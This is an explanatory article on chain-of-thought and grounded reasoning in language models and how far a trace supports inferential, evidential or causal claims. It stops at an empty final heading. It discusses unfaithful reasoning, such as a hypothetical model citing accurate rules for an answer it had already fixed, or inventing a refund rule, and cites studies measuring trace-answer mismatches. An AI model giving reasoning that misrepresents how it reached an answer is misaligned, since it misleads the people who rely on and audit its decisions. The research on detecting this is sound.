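# Chain-of-thought reasoning and grounded reasoning as support for a model's final output

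## What are chain-of-thought reasoning and grounded reasoning?

Chain-of-thought reasoning and grounded reasoning are two ways for a language model to write out reasons before it gives an answer. In chain-of-thought reasoning, the model reasons in ordinary prose and need not point to evidence for its claims. In grounded reasoning, the model ties its claims to evidence that a reader can look up, such as a passage in a document or a marked area of an image. People read this text to decide whether to rely on the answer. It is hard to say which kind supports the answer better, partly because the two overlap and partly because "support" can mean that the answer follows from the reasoning, that the evidence backs the reasoning, or that the reasoning produced the answer.

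### How a model writes a trace and then an answer

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word). Given some text, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software running the model picks one, either the most probable or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, and adds it to the end of the text. It then runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this process to produce both the reasoning and the answer.

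The text that the model writes between the question and the final output is the reasoning trace. The final output may be a label, a verdict or an action as well as an answer in the usual sense, though "answer" will do for short. Call the question *q*, the answer *a*, and the tokens of the trace *t*₁ to *t*ₙ. A model that answers at once draws its answer from the distribution

p(*a* | *q*),

where the bar means "given". A model that reasons first draws each token of the trace from p(*t*ᵢ | *q*, *t*₁, …, *t*ᵢ₋₁), and only then draws its answer from

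p(*a* | *q*, *t*₁, …, *t*ₙ).

Researchers describe this by saying that the model conditions its answer on the trace. This means only that the trace is part of the input when the model computes the answer, regardless of how much the trace affects the result.

An arithmetic problem shows why the extra text can help. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. When the model had to answer at once, it gave 27. When it reasoned first, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3. The 3 was then part of its input, so it only had to add 6 to get 9.

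A theoretical argument supports the same point. A transformer, the network design behind most language models, does a fixed number of layers of computation each time it runs, but some problems need more steps as they get larger. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) explains that written steps can get around this limit because the model can record a partial result and base later computation on it. The paper cites a proof by Merrill and Sabharwal that an idealized transformer allowed to write *t*(*n*) tokens on an input of length *n* can simulate any computation that takes a Turing machine (the standard abstract model of a computer) *t*(*n*) steps. The proof does not show how a real model uses the particular sentences in its trace.

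### From a prompting method to reasoning models

Shortly before the term "chain of thought" came into use, Nye and colleagues trained and prompted models to write out intermediate computations, mostly for tasks with computer programs, and called these "scratchpads", according to the survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022). Wei and colleagues turned the idea into a method that needed no training. They put a handful of worked examples into the prompt, each with a question, a chain of thought and an answer, and the model imitated the pattern on a new question. With eight examples, PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, achieved the best result then known on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Among the models of 2022, the gains appeared only in those of around 100 billion parameters, while smaller ones wrote fluent but illogical chains and did worse than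 when they answered directly. The examples soon proved unnecessary. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) records that a plain instruction such as "Let's think step by step" can trigger a chain of thought.

Wei and colleagues chose the name "chain of thought" over "explanation" because explanations usually come after the answer. The order mattered in their experiments. When the models gave the answer before the reasoning, they were about as accurate as with no reasoning at all. To test whether the additional computation alone would help, Wei and colleagues also had the models write a row of dots in place of the reasoning, and it did not help. They wrote that a chain of thought suggests how the model might have reached its answer, but that a full account of the computation remained an open question.

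Since OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, developers have trained "reasoning models", which reason at length before they answer, even when the prompt doesn't ask them to. Most users never see the reasoning traces, which range from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, according to OpenAI's documentation.

The main developers' programming interfaces usually give users only a summary of a model's reasoning, or nothing. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a documentation page for its Claude models, no setting returns the raw chain of thought. Users can ask for a summary written by a different model, and newer Claude models return no summary unless users request it. OpenAI also withholds the raw reasoning and provides a summary on request, according to a version of its *Reasoning models* written for GPT-5.5. Google returns only summaries of the thoughts of its Gemini 3 and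 2.5 models, also on request, although it bills for the full text. According to xAI's *Model Capabilities*, xAI encrypts the reasoning its Grok models return, so users can send it back to continue a conversation but cannot read it.

By contrast, DeepSeek's interface returns the chain of thought in a separate field from the answer, as DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* describes for the V4 models. Users can also read the chain of thought of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss, writes its raw reasoning to a separate "analysis" channel, a feature the company does not offer on its hosted models, according to OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*.

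These policies limit what an evaluator can study. The first model conditioned its answer on its original reasoning, not on another model's summary, and the summary may omit a flaw in the original. Asking for reasoning in the visible reply does not always solve the problem. Several Claude models, including Opus 5.5, may refuse to reproduce their internal reasoning there, and on some of them the user cannot turn off the hidden thinking. A step-by-step argument in such a model's visible reply may come after a longer one that nobody outside the company has read.

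### What makes reasoning grounded

Grounded reasoning is a reasoning trace that ties its claims to identified evidence so that a reader can check them. The source is the evidence, meaning the documents, images, records, rules or tool results that the model received or retrieved. An anchor is the pointer from a claim to its place in the source.

Take an invented example. A customer brings an item back to a shop and wants a refund. The shop gives a language model two documents, its refund policy and the record of the return. Rule 2 of the policy reads "No refunds for opened software." The record reads "Item: software. The seal was broken." The model's final output is "refuse the refund". Here is a trace in free prose that might precede it:

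> Shops usually refuse to take software back once the buyer has opened it, because the buyer could have made a copy. This buyer opened the software. So the shop should refuse the refund.

And here is a grounded one:

> Rule 2 of the policy is "No refunds for opened software." The return record reads "Item: software. The seal was broken." Software with a broken seal counts as opened, so rule 2 applies and the shop should refuse the refund.

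The policy and the record are the source, and the model had both in its input in either case. Only the grounded trace contains anchors (the rule number and the two quotations). A manager with the file open could check those in a few seconds. To check the free-prose trace, she would have to find out what shops usually do, and she would still not know her own shop's policy. But even the grounded trace has a claim without an anchor. The model supplied the idea that a broken seal counts as opening, which appears in neither document. Traces that anchor only some of their claims are common, so "grounded" is best thought of as a matter of degree.

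In the refund case, the decision is based on a stated rule. The trace needs to refer to both the rule and the fact that makes it apply, and it can get either wrong. For example, it might quote rule 2 correctly but wrongly apply it to a sealed box.

A more familiar form is the citation to a document. For *GRACE*, a benchmark for reasoning over supplied text, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) paired each question with its source documents and prompted ten models to reason step by step with explicit citations, which produced about 160,000 traces. Some questions require the model to join facts from several Wikipedia passages, and others, taken from law-school, business-school and civil-service exams, require deduction from a single passage. Citations differ in how much work they leave to the reader. If a citation points to a whole document, the reader has to find the relevant line, but if it gives a verbatim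 quotation, the reader can check it with a simple text search.

Tool results can also serve as a source. In an example from DeepSeek's documentation, a user asks about tomorrow's weather in Hangzhou. The model writes that it needs the date first and calls a date tool, which returns 19 April 2026. It then writes that tomorrow is 20 April, calls a weather tool with that date, gets back "Cloudy 7~13°C", and reports the forecast. Each tool call and its result stay in the log, where a reader can compare them with the answer. Grounding lets a reader check a claim against the evidence, but it doesn't establish that the evidence is true. The weather tool in this example is a stand-in that returns the same made-up line for every city. When the user next asks about Guangzhou, the model notes that the result matches Hangzhou's and still reports it, so both forecasts agree with their source even though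 the source is false.

With images, the anchor is usually a bounding box, a rectangle given by the coordinates of its corners. In *VGR* (short for visual grounded reasoning), Wang, Kang and colleagues (2025) built a model that writes these boxes in the middle of its trace. The system first cuts the image into crops and stores a detailed numerical encoding of them. To examine a region more closely, the model writes a special marker, four coordinates and a closing marker. The software then fetches the stored encoding of that region and inserts it into the model's input directly after the box, and the model continues writing. A footnote-style citation only points the reader to the evidence, but the box also puts that evidence back into the model's input.

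To teach the format, Wang and colleagues had a large existing model write example traces with boxes, then filtered them, in part by having another model check whether each cropped region matched its label. Only 14% of the first batch passed the filters, and a smaller model trained on the examples that passed raised the rate to 40%. The final set held about 158,000 examples. Where an example's answer was slightly off, the pipeline put in the correct answer and revised the reasoning to fit, so the model learned partly from reasoning adjusted to a known answer. On tests that depend on fine visual detail, the finished model beat its baseline, LLaVA-NeXT-7B, by 12.9 points on questions about charts and 7.1 on questions about diagrams, using about 30% as many image tokens. These accuracy gains don't establish whether the box in any given trace contains what the trace claims to have found there.

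### Where the two kinds overlap

Most of these grounded traces are also chains of thought. Pham and colleagues call their traces, which include citations, "CoT traces", and Wang and colleagues present VGR as an extension of the text-only chain of thought. Nwadike and colleagues use a wider category, externalized reasoning, for explicit intermediate steps that an observer can inspect, including text, symbols and records of tool use. In practice, comparing "chain of thought" with "grounded reasoning" nearly always means comparing traces without anchors to traces with them. This distinction is sometimes unclear. If a model begins its answer to a word problem with "The cafeteria had 23 apples originally", it is repeating the question accurately, and a reader can easily check that, though the model has not pointed to anything.

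The word "grounded" can also cause confusion because authors use it in several senses, sometimes within one paper. Pham and colleagues describe models as "grounded with" reference documents, meaning that the models received the documents as input. They also call a deduction "grounded" when the documents actually support it. And they use "Grounding" as the name for the half of their benchmark that covers factual claims, while the other half covers deduction. In research on images, grounding often means finding the region that a phrase refers to.

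For comparing traces, the useful sense of "grounded reasoning" is the one about form, in which the trace cites evidence that a reader can look up. The reader can then test whether the evidence supports the claim. If the model in the refund case had quoted a rule that the shop never wrote, its trace would still have the form of grounded reasoning, but the manager would discover the error as soon as she opened the policy.

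## What does it mean for reasoning to support a final answer?

The manager in the refund case might ask whether the model's trace supports its decision to refuse. The answer depends on which of the three meanings of "support" she has in mind, because a trace can give any one kind of support without the other two.

### Three kinds of support

Let *q* be the question, *R* the source and *a* the answer, as before, and let *S* be the trace, now divided into steps *s*₁ to *s*ₙ. A step is usually a sentence, but a closing sentence that only states the answer doesn't count, because the answer would trivially follow from it.

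Inferential support means that the answer follows from the steps, if a reader grants them:

*q*, *S* ⇒ *a*

The arrow stands for "is enough to establish". In a mathematical proof that means strict deduction, but in a refund dispute it is enough that a careful reader who accepted every step would choose this answer over the alternatives. To test whether the reasoning meets the standard, an evaluator shows someone *q* and *S* but withholds *R*, because a reader who has the file may use it to fill a gap in the trace without noticing.

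Evidential support means that the source backs the steps:

*R* ⇒ *s*ᵢ, for every *i* from 1 to *n*

Each step must either appear in the source or follow validly from it. For a task without documents, such as a school word problem, the question serves as the source.

Causal support means that the model gave this answer because of the trace. The test is to put a different trace, *S*′, in place of *S* and compare

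p(*a* | *q*, *R*, *S*) with p(*a* | *q*, *R*, *S*′).

If the probability of the answer hardly moves whatever *S*′ contains, there is no sign that the answer depended on the trace.

Inferential and evidential support are relations between texts, so anyone who has the texts can check them without running the model. Causal support concerns whether the reasoning led a particular model to its answer on a particular occasion, which can't be determined from the texts alone.

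When a trace has both inferential and evidential support, the source supports the reasoning and the reasoning supports the answer, so the source indirectly supports the answer. That indirect support can be much weaker than the support for any single step. If "is enough to establish" means "makes 90% likely", and an argument needs five independent steps, the chance that all five are true is 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

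### Eight versions of one refusal

Strictly speaking, the grounded trace in the refund case has no evidence for one of its steps, that a broken seal counts as opening. If the model had left that step out, the refusal would no longer quite follow. To close this gap, suppose the shop adds a rule 3 to its policy: "Software with a broken seal counts as opened."

Suppose four traces all end in a refusal. The first cites rules 2 and 3 and the broken seal in the record, so it has both inferential and evidential support. The second reads, "Rule 4 allows refunds only within 14 days. The buyer came back after 20." The refusal follows from this, but the policy has no rule 4 and the record gives no dates. The third reads, "Rule 2 is about refunds for software. This item is software." Both steps match the file, but they would also be true if the box were still sealed, so the refusal does not follow. The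 fourth contains only the claim that the buyer was rude to the cashier, which the record doesn't mention and which would not bar a refund anyway.

Each of these traces may or may not have caused the answer, which makes eight cases.

| Content of the trace | Inferential | Evidential | Causal | What a reader may conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules 2 and 3, broken seal | yes | yes | yes | The policy calls for a refusal, and the model refused because of this argument. |
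| Rules 2 and 3, broken seal | yes | yes | no | The policy calls for a refusal. Why the model refused is unknown. |
| Invented 14-day limit | yes | no | yes | The model refused because of a rule that does not exist. The trace gives the shop no ground for refusing. |
| Invented 14-day limit | yes | no | no | The trace gives the shop no ground for refusing, and correcting it would not change the answer. |
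| Item is software | no | yes | yes | The answer depended on true facts that do not establish it. The model may refuse sealed software too. |
| Item is software | no | yes | no | The facts are accurate, but they neither justify the refusal nor explain it. |
| Rude buyer | no | no | yes | The answer depended on an unfounded and irrelevant claim. The shop should look at the model's other decisions. |
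| Rude buyer | no | no | no | The trace is useless for judging either the refund or the model. |

In the second row, the trace is well cited but the answer was already fixed. Suppose training left the model with a strong tendency to refuse refunds on any software, so that it answers "refuse" after almost any trace. It has also learned to cite rules, so it cites rules 2 and 3. The manager checks the citations, finds them accurate and rightly upholds the refusal. But she would be wrong to infer that the model applies rule 2, and she may find this out when a customer returns a sealed box and the model refuses that refund too.

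In the third row, the trace is false and did cause the answer. If someone edits the trace to put the buyer's return on day 10, the model approves the refund. The manager can't defend the refusal by pointing to the 14-day limit, but she now knows what went wrong.

"Refuse" is the correct answer in all eight rows under the shop's policy, so a test that scores only answers cannot tell them apart. Real traces have the same problem. The survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) cites findings from the ProcessBench benchmark that invalid traces with correct answers are common on hard problems. Their rate reached 51.8% on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level mathematics problems. Some of these models may have guessed the answer directly from the question, which the survey calls shortcut reasoning.

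### Reasons that justify and reasons that explain

Philosophers make a similar distinction about human action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) separates normative reasons, which count in favour of an action, from motivating reasons, for which someone acts. Its example is a tax on sugary drinks that would reduce child obesity, which is a normative reason for a Chancellor to introduce it. A corrupt Chancellor might instead introduce it because it will benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company. Reducing obesity would still be a good reason for the tax, but it would not be why she acted. Similarly, the well-cited trace for an already fixed answer can give good reasons for the answer that are not why the model gave it.

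Shakespeare's Othello is the opposite case. He kills Desdemona because he believes she is unfaithful. She is faithful, so the reason he acts on is false and he has no normative reason to kill her. Similarly, the invented 14-day limit led to the refusal but could not justify it.

The entry uses Othello to introduce explanatory reasons as a further kind of reason. Desdemona's supposed infidelity motivates Othello to kill her, while the fact that he believes she was unfaithful explains the killing. Causal support is closer to explanation than to motivation. It requires that the answer depended on the trace, but does not settle whether a language model can act in light of a consideration as a person does.

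Other reasons can also outweigh a normative reason. A joke being funny is a reason to tell it, but the embarrassment it would cause someone may outweigh that. The same is true of reasons based on shop policies. Suppose another rule entitles buyers of faulty goods to a refund whatever the condition of the packaging, and the record also shows that the software would not install. If a trace included only rules 2 and 3, every step would match the file and a reader without the file would agree that the refusal follows, but the refusal would be wrong. Checking each step does not catch this, so the evaluator also has to look for what the trace left out.

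A refusal is a verdict as well as an action, and verdicts are similar to beliefs. Epistemologists ask what makes something the reason for which a person holds a belief, rather than just a good reason the person has. They call this the basing relation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* discusses a case from Keith Lehrer that is similar to the well-cited trace. A superstitious lawyer believes that his client is innocent of a murder because the cards indicate it. He then re-examines the evidence and finds a complicated but sound argument for the client's innocence. He recognizes that the argument is sound, but it could not have convinced him without the cards, because everyone, including him, badly wants the case closed.

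Lehrer thought the argument could give the lawyer knowledge even though it did not cause his belief. Alvin Goldman found this unconvincing, because a man who fixes his belief solely by the cards does not seem to know anything. A client relying on the lawyer's work can set this dispute aside, because the client needs only the argument, which a court can examine for itself. But anyone thinking of hiring the lawyer for another case should worry that he lets the cards decide what he believes.

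Philosophers also offer accounts of basing that look much like the test for causal support. Kevin McCain's starts from the idea that one thing causes another if changing the first would change the second in a regular way, setting aside redundant causes. The encyclopedia illustrates redundancy with a table that has a leg at each corner and a fifth in the middle, where either the four corner legs or the middle leg alone would hold it up. The table would stay up without the middle leg, even though that leg was bearing weight. Similarly, a model that writes a trace still has the source in its input. If an evaluator replaces the trace, the model may reach the same refusal by reading rule 2 directly, so an unchanged answer does not prove that the original trace had no effect.

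A changed answer can also mislead. In an example from Alvin Plantinga, a man is so rattled at seeing Sylvia that he drops his tea, scalds his leg and comes to believe that his leg hurts. Seeing her helped cause the belief but is not part of his grounds for it. Similarly, a trace might affect an answer merely because it contains the word "refuse" several times, while the argument around the word has no effect. To test whether the argument mattered, an evaluator has to change it while keeping such features the same.

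### What the literature calls them

The terms "inferential", "evidential" and "causal" support are not standard in research on language models. To organize the existing terms, Lee and Hockenmaier sort the criteria that researchers apply to reasoning traces into four groups.

Groundedness is the core of evidential support. A step is grounded if it is true to the query, which here means the question together with any evidence supplied. If a retrieved document gives the drummer Buddy Rich's birthplace as New York and a step in the trace gives it as Chicago, that step is ungrounded.

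A step is valid if it contains no error of reasoning, such as a miscalculation or a conclusion that earlier steps do not entail. If a trace has stated that Einstein was born in 1879 and died aged 76, it is invalid to continue that he died in 1965. Which kind of support an invalid step undermines depends on where it occurs. An invalid move from the last step to the answer is a failure of inferential support, while one in the middle of the trace is a failure of evidential support, because it produces a step that does not derive from the source.

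A reasoning step is coherent if earlier steps have introduced what it depends on. "Next, we add 42 to 16" is incoherent if nothing has explained where the 42 came from. Such a step may still be valid, because a reader could eventually work out the missing part. How much a writer may leave out is partly a matter of taste. According to the survey, two annotation projects disagreed on whether the same trivial step was necessary.

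A step has utility if it helps to reach the correct answer. In the Game of 24, where the player has to make 24 from four given numbers, the step 5 + 7 = 12 is useful with 5, 7, 6 and 4, because 12 − 6 = 6 and 6 × 4 = 24. Causal support differs from utility because it concerns the answer the model gave, right or wrong. For example, the invented 14-day limit caused the model's answer whether or not the shop should have refused.

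None of the four groups is causal support. Lee and Hockenmaier note that some researchers use "faithfulness" for how accurately a trace represents the model's internal process, but they place that sense under coherence, reasoning that an answer is unfaithful if the previous steps do not support it. This does not separate coherence from causal support, because a perfectly coherent trace can precede an answer that was already fixed. The two also find that "faithfulness" more often means consistency with the query and the previous steps, which combines groundedness with validity. A paper that calls its traces faithful may therefore be claiming any of the three kinds of support.

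Tests of automatic evaluators suggest that the differences matter in practice. The survey draws on REVEAL, a benchmark that scores evaluators on how well they judge groundedness and validity in commonsense reasoning. Evaluators' scores on the two were only weakly related. A model built to decide whether one sentence follows from another did well on groundedness but scored more than 10 points below LLM judges (language models used to rate outputs) on validity. A single "reasoning quality" score from one evaluator could easily hide such a weakness.

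Nwadike and colleagues use two terms where Lee and Hockenmaier have four. A trace is valid if its steps are correct under the rules of the domain and consistent with each other and with the conclusion. It is faithful if it reflects the information the model relied on. They stress that a faithful trace can be wrong. They also grade the evidence behind claims that a model reasons. At level 0 researchers report only whether answers are correct, at level 1 they also show the traces, and at level 2 they have checked the steps. For level 2 they propose two measures, the step validity rate and the verified solution rate. With *N* traces, where trace *j* has *T*ⱼ steps and *v*ⱼₜ is 1 if step *t* passes the check and 0 if it fails,

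SVR = (1/*N*) Σⱼ (1/*T*ⱼ) Σₜ *v*ⱼₜ

VSR = (1/*N*) Σⱼ Πₜ *v*ⱼₜ

If one four-step trace is flawless and another has a single bad step, the step validity rate is the average of 1 and 3/4, or 0.875. The verified solution rate is 0.5, because one bad step reduces a trace's score to zero. Neither figure shows whether the bad step misquoted the source or drew a bad inference, since either error makes a step invalid. The two rates also don't measure whether the traces caused the answers. To test that, Nwadike and colleagues recommend also measuring the share of targeted edits to a trace that change the answer as expected.

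Pham and colleagues draw the line elsewhere, between process faithfulness (causal support) and context faithfulness (evidential support, with the validity of deductions included).

Causal support and process faithfulness are not quite the same. Suppose a model settles on "refuse" by applying rule 2 before writing anything, and then writes a trace that accurately describes what it did. The trace is faithful to the process, but it does not causally support the answer, because replacing it would not change the answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) explains that researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly and have to rely on indirect tests. Different tests depend on different assumptions, and their conclusions can vary with the task and the model.

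### Why a convincing trace may support nothing

Plausibility is how convincing a trace seems to a reader. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that researchers kept confusing plausibility with faithfulness, and that this was dangerous. They describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the judge assumes the explanation reflects how the model reached its prediction, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because it encourages unwarranted trust.

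Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not use human judgments of an explanation's quality. People cannot see how the model works, which is why they need an explanation, so they can only report how convincing they find it. Jacovi and Goldberg also exclude human-provided correct answers, because an evaluator should be able to explain a model's mistakes as readily as its successes.

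An explanation can help people make better decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights words in a model's input. It highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and reject the odd ones, so their decisions improve, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

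Their argument concerns faithfulness, but plausibility does not establish the other kinds of support either. The invented rule 4 sounds like a real shop policy, and a manager who doesn't open the file may well believe it. A reader who already thinks the shop should refuse may not notice that "this item is software" doesn't establish this. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility as being convincing about the prediction, whether or not the model was correct.

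However, the ban on human judgment should not extend to evidential and inferential support. A person can compare a quotation with the policy, or check whether a conclusion goes beyond its premises. These are judgments about the texts, which people can make well or badly. A busy reader may skip these checks and judge the trace by how it sounds.

Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as all or nothing. They argue that every explanation simplifies, so a determined critic can always find a case where it departs from the model's actual process. They prefer to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given use, on a given task or kind of input. The yes and no entries in the refund table also leave out differences of degree. A source may support nine steps out of ten, and a new trace may lower the probability of an answer from 95% to 60% without changing which answer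 is most likely.

### Which kind matters for which use

Someone who wants to check a verdict needs inferential and evidential support. If the policy bars the refund and the trace shows which part of the policy does so, the manager can uphold the refusal even if the model would have refused without that reasoning. Causal support would not strengthen the case she makes to the customer.

An auditor who wants to know how the model makes decisions most needs causal support. If the invented 14-day limit caused the refusal, it is more useful to the auditor than accurate citations that had no effect, because it points to a fault the developer can try to fix. The accurate citations could reassure the auditor even if the model refuses every software refund.

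It is harder for reasoning to support predictions about a model's other answers. Knowing that a reason caused one answer helps only if the same reason will operate in the next case, and a model that made up a 14-day limit in one case may make up something else in another. Researchers can test this by measuring simulatability, which is how much an explanation improves a reader's predictions of the model's other answers. The results depend heavily on the test cases. If the model refuses all software refunds and cites rule 2 each time, a reader who believes the citations will predict its answer correctly for every opened box and go wrong only when the test includes a sealed one.

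## Does the answer follow from the reasoning?

An evaluator can check inferential support, meaning whether the reasoning leads to the answer, with only the question, the trace and the answer. But if she knows the answer, she may fill gaps in the reasoning without noticing, so researchers often hide the answer and test whether she can recover it from the trace.

### Hiding the answer

The test has four steps.

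1. Delete the final output, and delete every sentence in the trace that states it.
2. Give an evaluator, who may be a person or a language model, the question, the possible answers and what is left of the trace. Withhold the source.
3. Ask which answer the trace leads to, and allow "inconclusive" as a reply.
4. Compare the reply with the model's answer. The trace passes only if the two match.

In the refund case, the trace with the invented 14-day limit passes because an evaluator who reads it will reply "refuse". For the trace where the only information given is that the item is software, the evaluator should reply "inconclusive".

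It isn't always obvious what to delete. The grounded trace ends with the statement that rule 2 applies and the shop should refuse the refund. An evaluator clearly has to delete the part about refusing the refund. But "rule 2 applies" is a real step in the argument that also nearly states the answer, because rule 2 bars refunds. She should decide what to delete in such cases before she sees any results.

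The evaluator can be the same model that wrote the trace. *TrAC* (2026), which describes a method for estimating whether a model's answer is correct, gives an algebra example. The trace says that dividing both sides by 3 gives *x* − 2 = 8, and the model then answers 8, a number copied from the middle of the working. When the software keeps the trace, adds the words "The final answer is" and has the model continue, the model writes 10, which is what the trace implies.

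A capable evaluator may also correct a bad trace instead of following it. *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026) applies the test to flawed working behind students' wrong answers to mathematics problems. A model reads the working with the final answer masked and continues it. If it arrives at the student's wrong answer, the working does lead there. Sometimes it arrives at the correct answer instead, and the paper counts those cases separately because the model has repaired the mistake. A useful control is to ask the evaluator the same question without the trace. If it picks the model's answer just as often, a pass is only weak evidence that the answer follows from the trace.

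### Reasoning in six languages

In *Beg to Differ*, Ovalle, Ross and colleagues (2025) ran an answer-hidden test on about 65,000 reasoning traces. The questions came from Global MMLU, a multilingual set of multiple-choice exam questions, and mostly tested factual knowledge of subjects such as history and government. Six models from the Llama and Qwen families reasoned step by step in English, Spanish, Hindi, Arabic, Korean and Ukrainian. The team machine-translated the non-English traces into English and removed the final answer from every trace. An evaluator then chose one of the original options or "inconclusive". The trace inconsistency rate is the share of traces where this choice differed from the model's answer.

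Human annotators tried the task first. Over 72 annotations, two people chose the same answer 80% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.7 (0 means no agreement beyond chance and 1 means perfect agreement). They agreed less on whether a trace was logically coherent, with a kappa of 0.39, which is a point in favour of asking which answer a trace leads to rather than how coherent it is.

Llama-4-Scout, one of the six models tested, then judged the full set. The table gives the lowest and highest rates among the six.

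| Language | All answers | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.9–3.1% | 0.6–2.0% | 3.4–12.9% |
| Spanish | 1.7–4.2% | 0.7–2.4% | 8.1–17.1% |
| Ukrainian | 2.3–4.9% | 0.7–1.9% | 9.0–20.6% |
| Arabic | 3.2–6.1% | 0.9–2.1% | 13.3–21.8% |
| Hindi | 3.2–8.0% | 1.0–2.7% | 11.6–27.0% |
| Korean | 8.5–13.3% | 6.3–8.9% | 18.0–28.1% |

Ovalle and colleagues emphasize that the rate for languages in non-Latin scripts was at least about double the rate for English and Spanish. Korean accounts for much of this difference. The rate for Ukrainian, which also uses a non-Latin script, was close to the rate for Spanish. Korean was also the only language with a rate above 3% when the answer was correct, which could mean that something went wrong in translation. The one translation check the paper describes in detail covered 30 Spanish traces, two of which had errors.

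In every language, mismatches were much more common when the model's answer was wrong. Ovalle and colleagues suggest that mismatches may reflect the model's uncertainty, in which case they could serve as a warning. But the judge may also have known the right answer and chosen it despite an instruction to use no outside knowledge, which would produce the same pattern.

The judge is the weak point of the study. Its choice matched the human consensus on only 15 of 24 traces. It agreed with the tested models far more often than that, so if those 24 traces were typical, people would have found many more mismatches than it did. The sample is too small to settle this, but the prompt was certainly lenient. Under its instructions, the judge had to pick the answer that the trace most likely supported, even if the support was weak or confused. One of the prompt's worked examples is a trace reading "I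 think the answer is B because Mars is the biggest planet", for which the desired reply is B. A trace could therefore pass just by stating an answer before the part that the team cut off.

The judge could also fail a good trace. In an example from the paper's appendix, the question is where population has grown fastest. The judge chose option A, even though the trace rejects A because Africa does not have the lowest economic growth, and accepts option D, which describes Africa as poor with steady growth. In another example, the trace really did fail. The question was what share of the world's population lived in poorer countries in 1997, and the model's reasoning ended with 40% or 55% as suggestions and a statement that more data was needed.

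The team used the human annotations to draw up a list of error types, including contradictions, conflicting facts, traces that end with several answers, and irrelevant content. When the judge applied the list, the most common errors were ambiguous facts (24%), unsupported claims (23%), and illogical leaps (18%). An unsupported claim lacks evidential support, but it need not break inferential support. For example, the paper faults the population trace for giving no data on Africa's growth, but a reader who accepts the trace's claim about that growth can still reach D.

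### When a phone agent says one thing and does another

For an AI agent, the final output may be an action. *Say One Thing, Do Another?* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studies models that operate a phone. At each step, the model receives an instruction and a screenshot, writes a short chain of thought and outputs an action, such as a tap at certain coordinates. The datasets record the correct action for each step. The paper calls it an "execution gap" when the chain of thought implies the correct action but the model outputs a different one, and a "reasoning gap" when the model outputs the correct action but the chain of thought implies a different one.

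Dong and colleagues sampled 1,800 steps from three models and three datasets to find out what action the traces implied. Two annotators saw the screenshot, the instruction, the trace and the correct action. They marked the trace 1 if it implied that action, 0 if it implied another, and NA if they could not decide, for instance because the trace was badly incomplete. The team kept the 1,431 steps that both annotators marked 1 or both marked 0.

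For the full datasets, AgentCPM-GUI-8B, one of the agents under test, served as an automatic evaluator. It read each trace and predicted the action the trace implied. Its verdicts matched the annotators' on 77% to 94% of the steps the team had kept. The team had kept only steps on which the annotators agreed, so the evaluator probably did worse on the rest.

Across 18 combinations of six models and three datasets, the execution gap ranged from 2.3% to 21.8% of steps, the reasoning gap from 2.1% to 10.6%, and their sum from 10.4% to 24.6%. The execution gap was the larger of the two in 14 combinations. Dong and colleagues take this to mean that models often reason correctly but then fail to turn the reasoning into a precise action.

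These figures are less reliable than they look. In three of the nine combinations with human labels, the evaluator's error rate was higher than the total gap it reported. The evaluator also sees the screenshot, which it needs to interpret phrases like "the confirm button below". It can therefore work out the right action by itself and credit the trace with it, which would inflate the execution gap. The largest execution gaps were on CAGUI, a dataset of Chinese apps, where the evaluator chose the right action 91% of the time when acting as an agent.

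Some gaps are also trivial. In the paper's example of a reasoning gap, the trace gives the action as clicking the back button in the top left corner of a news app, and the model presses the phone's back key. Both would probably have had the same effect. But the method misses any step where the trace implies one wrong action and the model takes another, because it compares each of them only with the correct action. The study shows that traces and actions sometimes disagree, but it doesn't reliably measure how often.

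### Asking the question directly

The alternative is to show the evaluator everything, including the answer, and ask whether the explanation justifies the answer. This works for open-ended outputs, which have no list of options. It can also catch an answer that ignores part of the reasoning, such as when a trace raises a serious objection to a plan and then endorses the plan anyway. The answer-hidden test records a match in that case.

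Santano (2026), in *Reasoning Consistency Scanning*, used Claude Opus 4.6 to judge whether a model's answer follows from its reasoning. The judge looks for six faults: the reasoning may be absent, contradictory, confused or too thin, or the answer may reverse the reasoning's conclusion or omit a consideration raised in it. In records of AI safety evaluations, Santano found inconsistency rates from 0% to 26%, with higher rates mostly on multiple-choice tests. The 26% rate was for Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose interface returns only a summary of the reasoning, so some of those faults may come from the summary.

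Santano first tried the judge on 60 transcripts, many of which she had edited to add a fault. Its overall recall (the share of true cases it identified) was 0.71, and it correctly labelled none of the five transcripts with contradictory reasoning. A low inconsistency rate from such a judge is weak evidence that the reasoning is sound. Nwadike and colleagues prefer explicit mechanical checks to judgments of plausibility when a task allows them.

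Developers can also train a model using direct judgments of whether its reasoning supports its answer. In *MedAD-R1*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to find abnormalities in medical images. A second model scores each trace on five yes-or-no points, including whether the reasoning logically supports the answer. Another point is whether the image backs the described findings, because a reward for agreement alone could encourage consistent but invented explanations. The reward for reasoning is zero if the answer is wrong, even when the reasoning supports it. Otherwise it is the average of the five scores, so a trace that fails only on supporting its answer still gets 0.8.

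### When the trace gives the answer away

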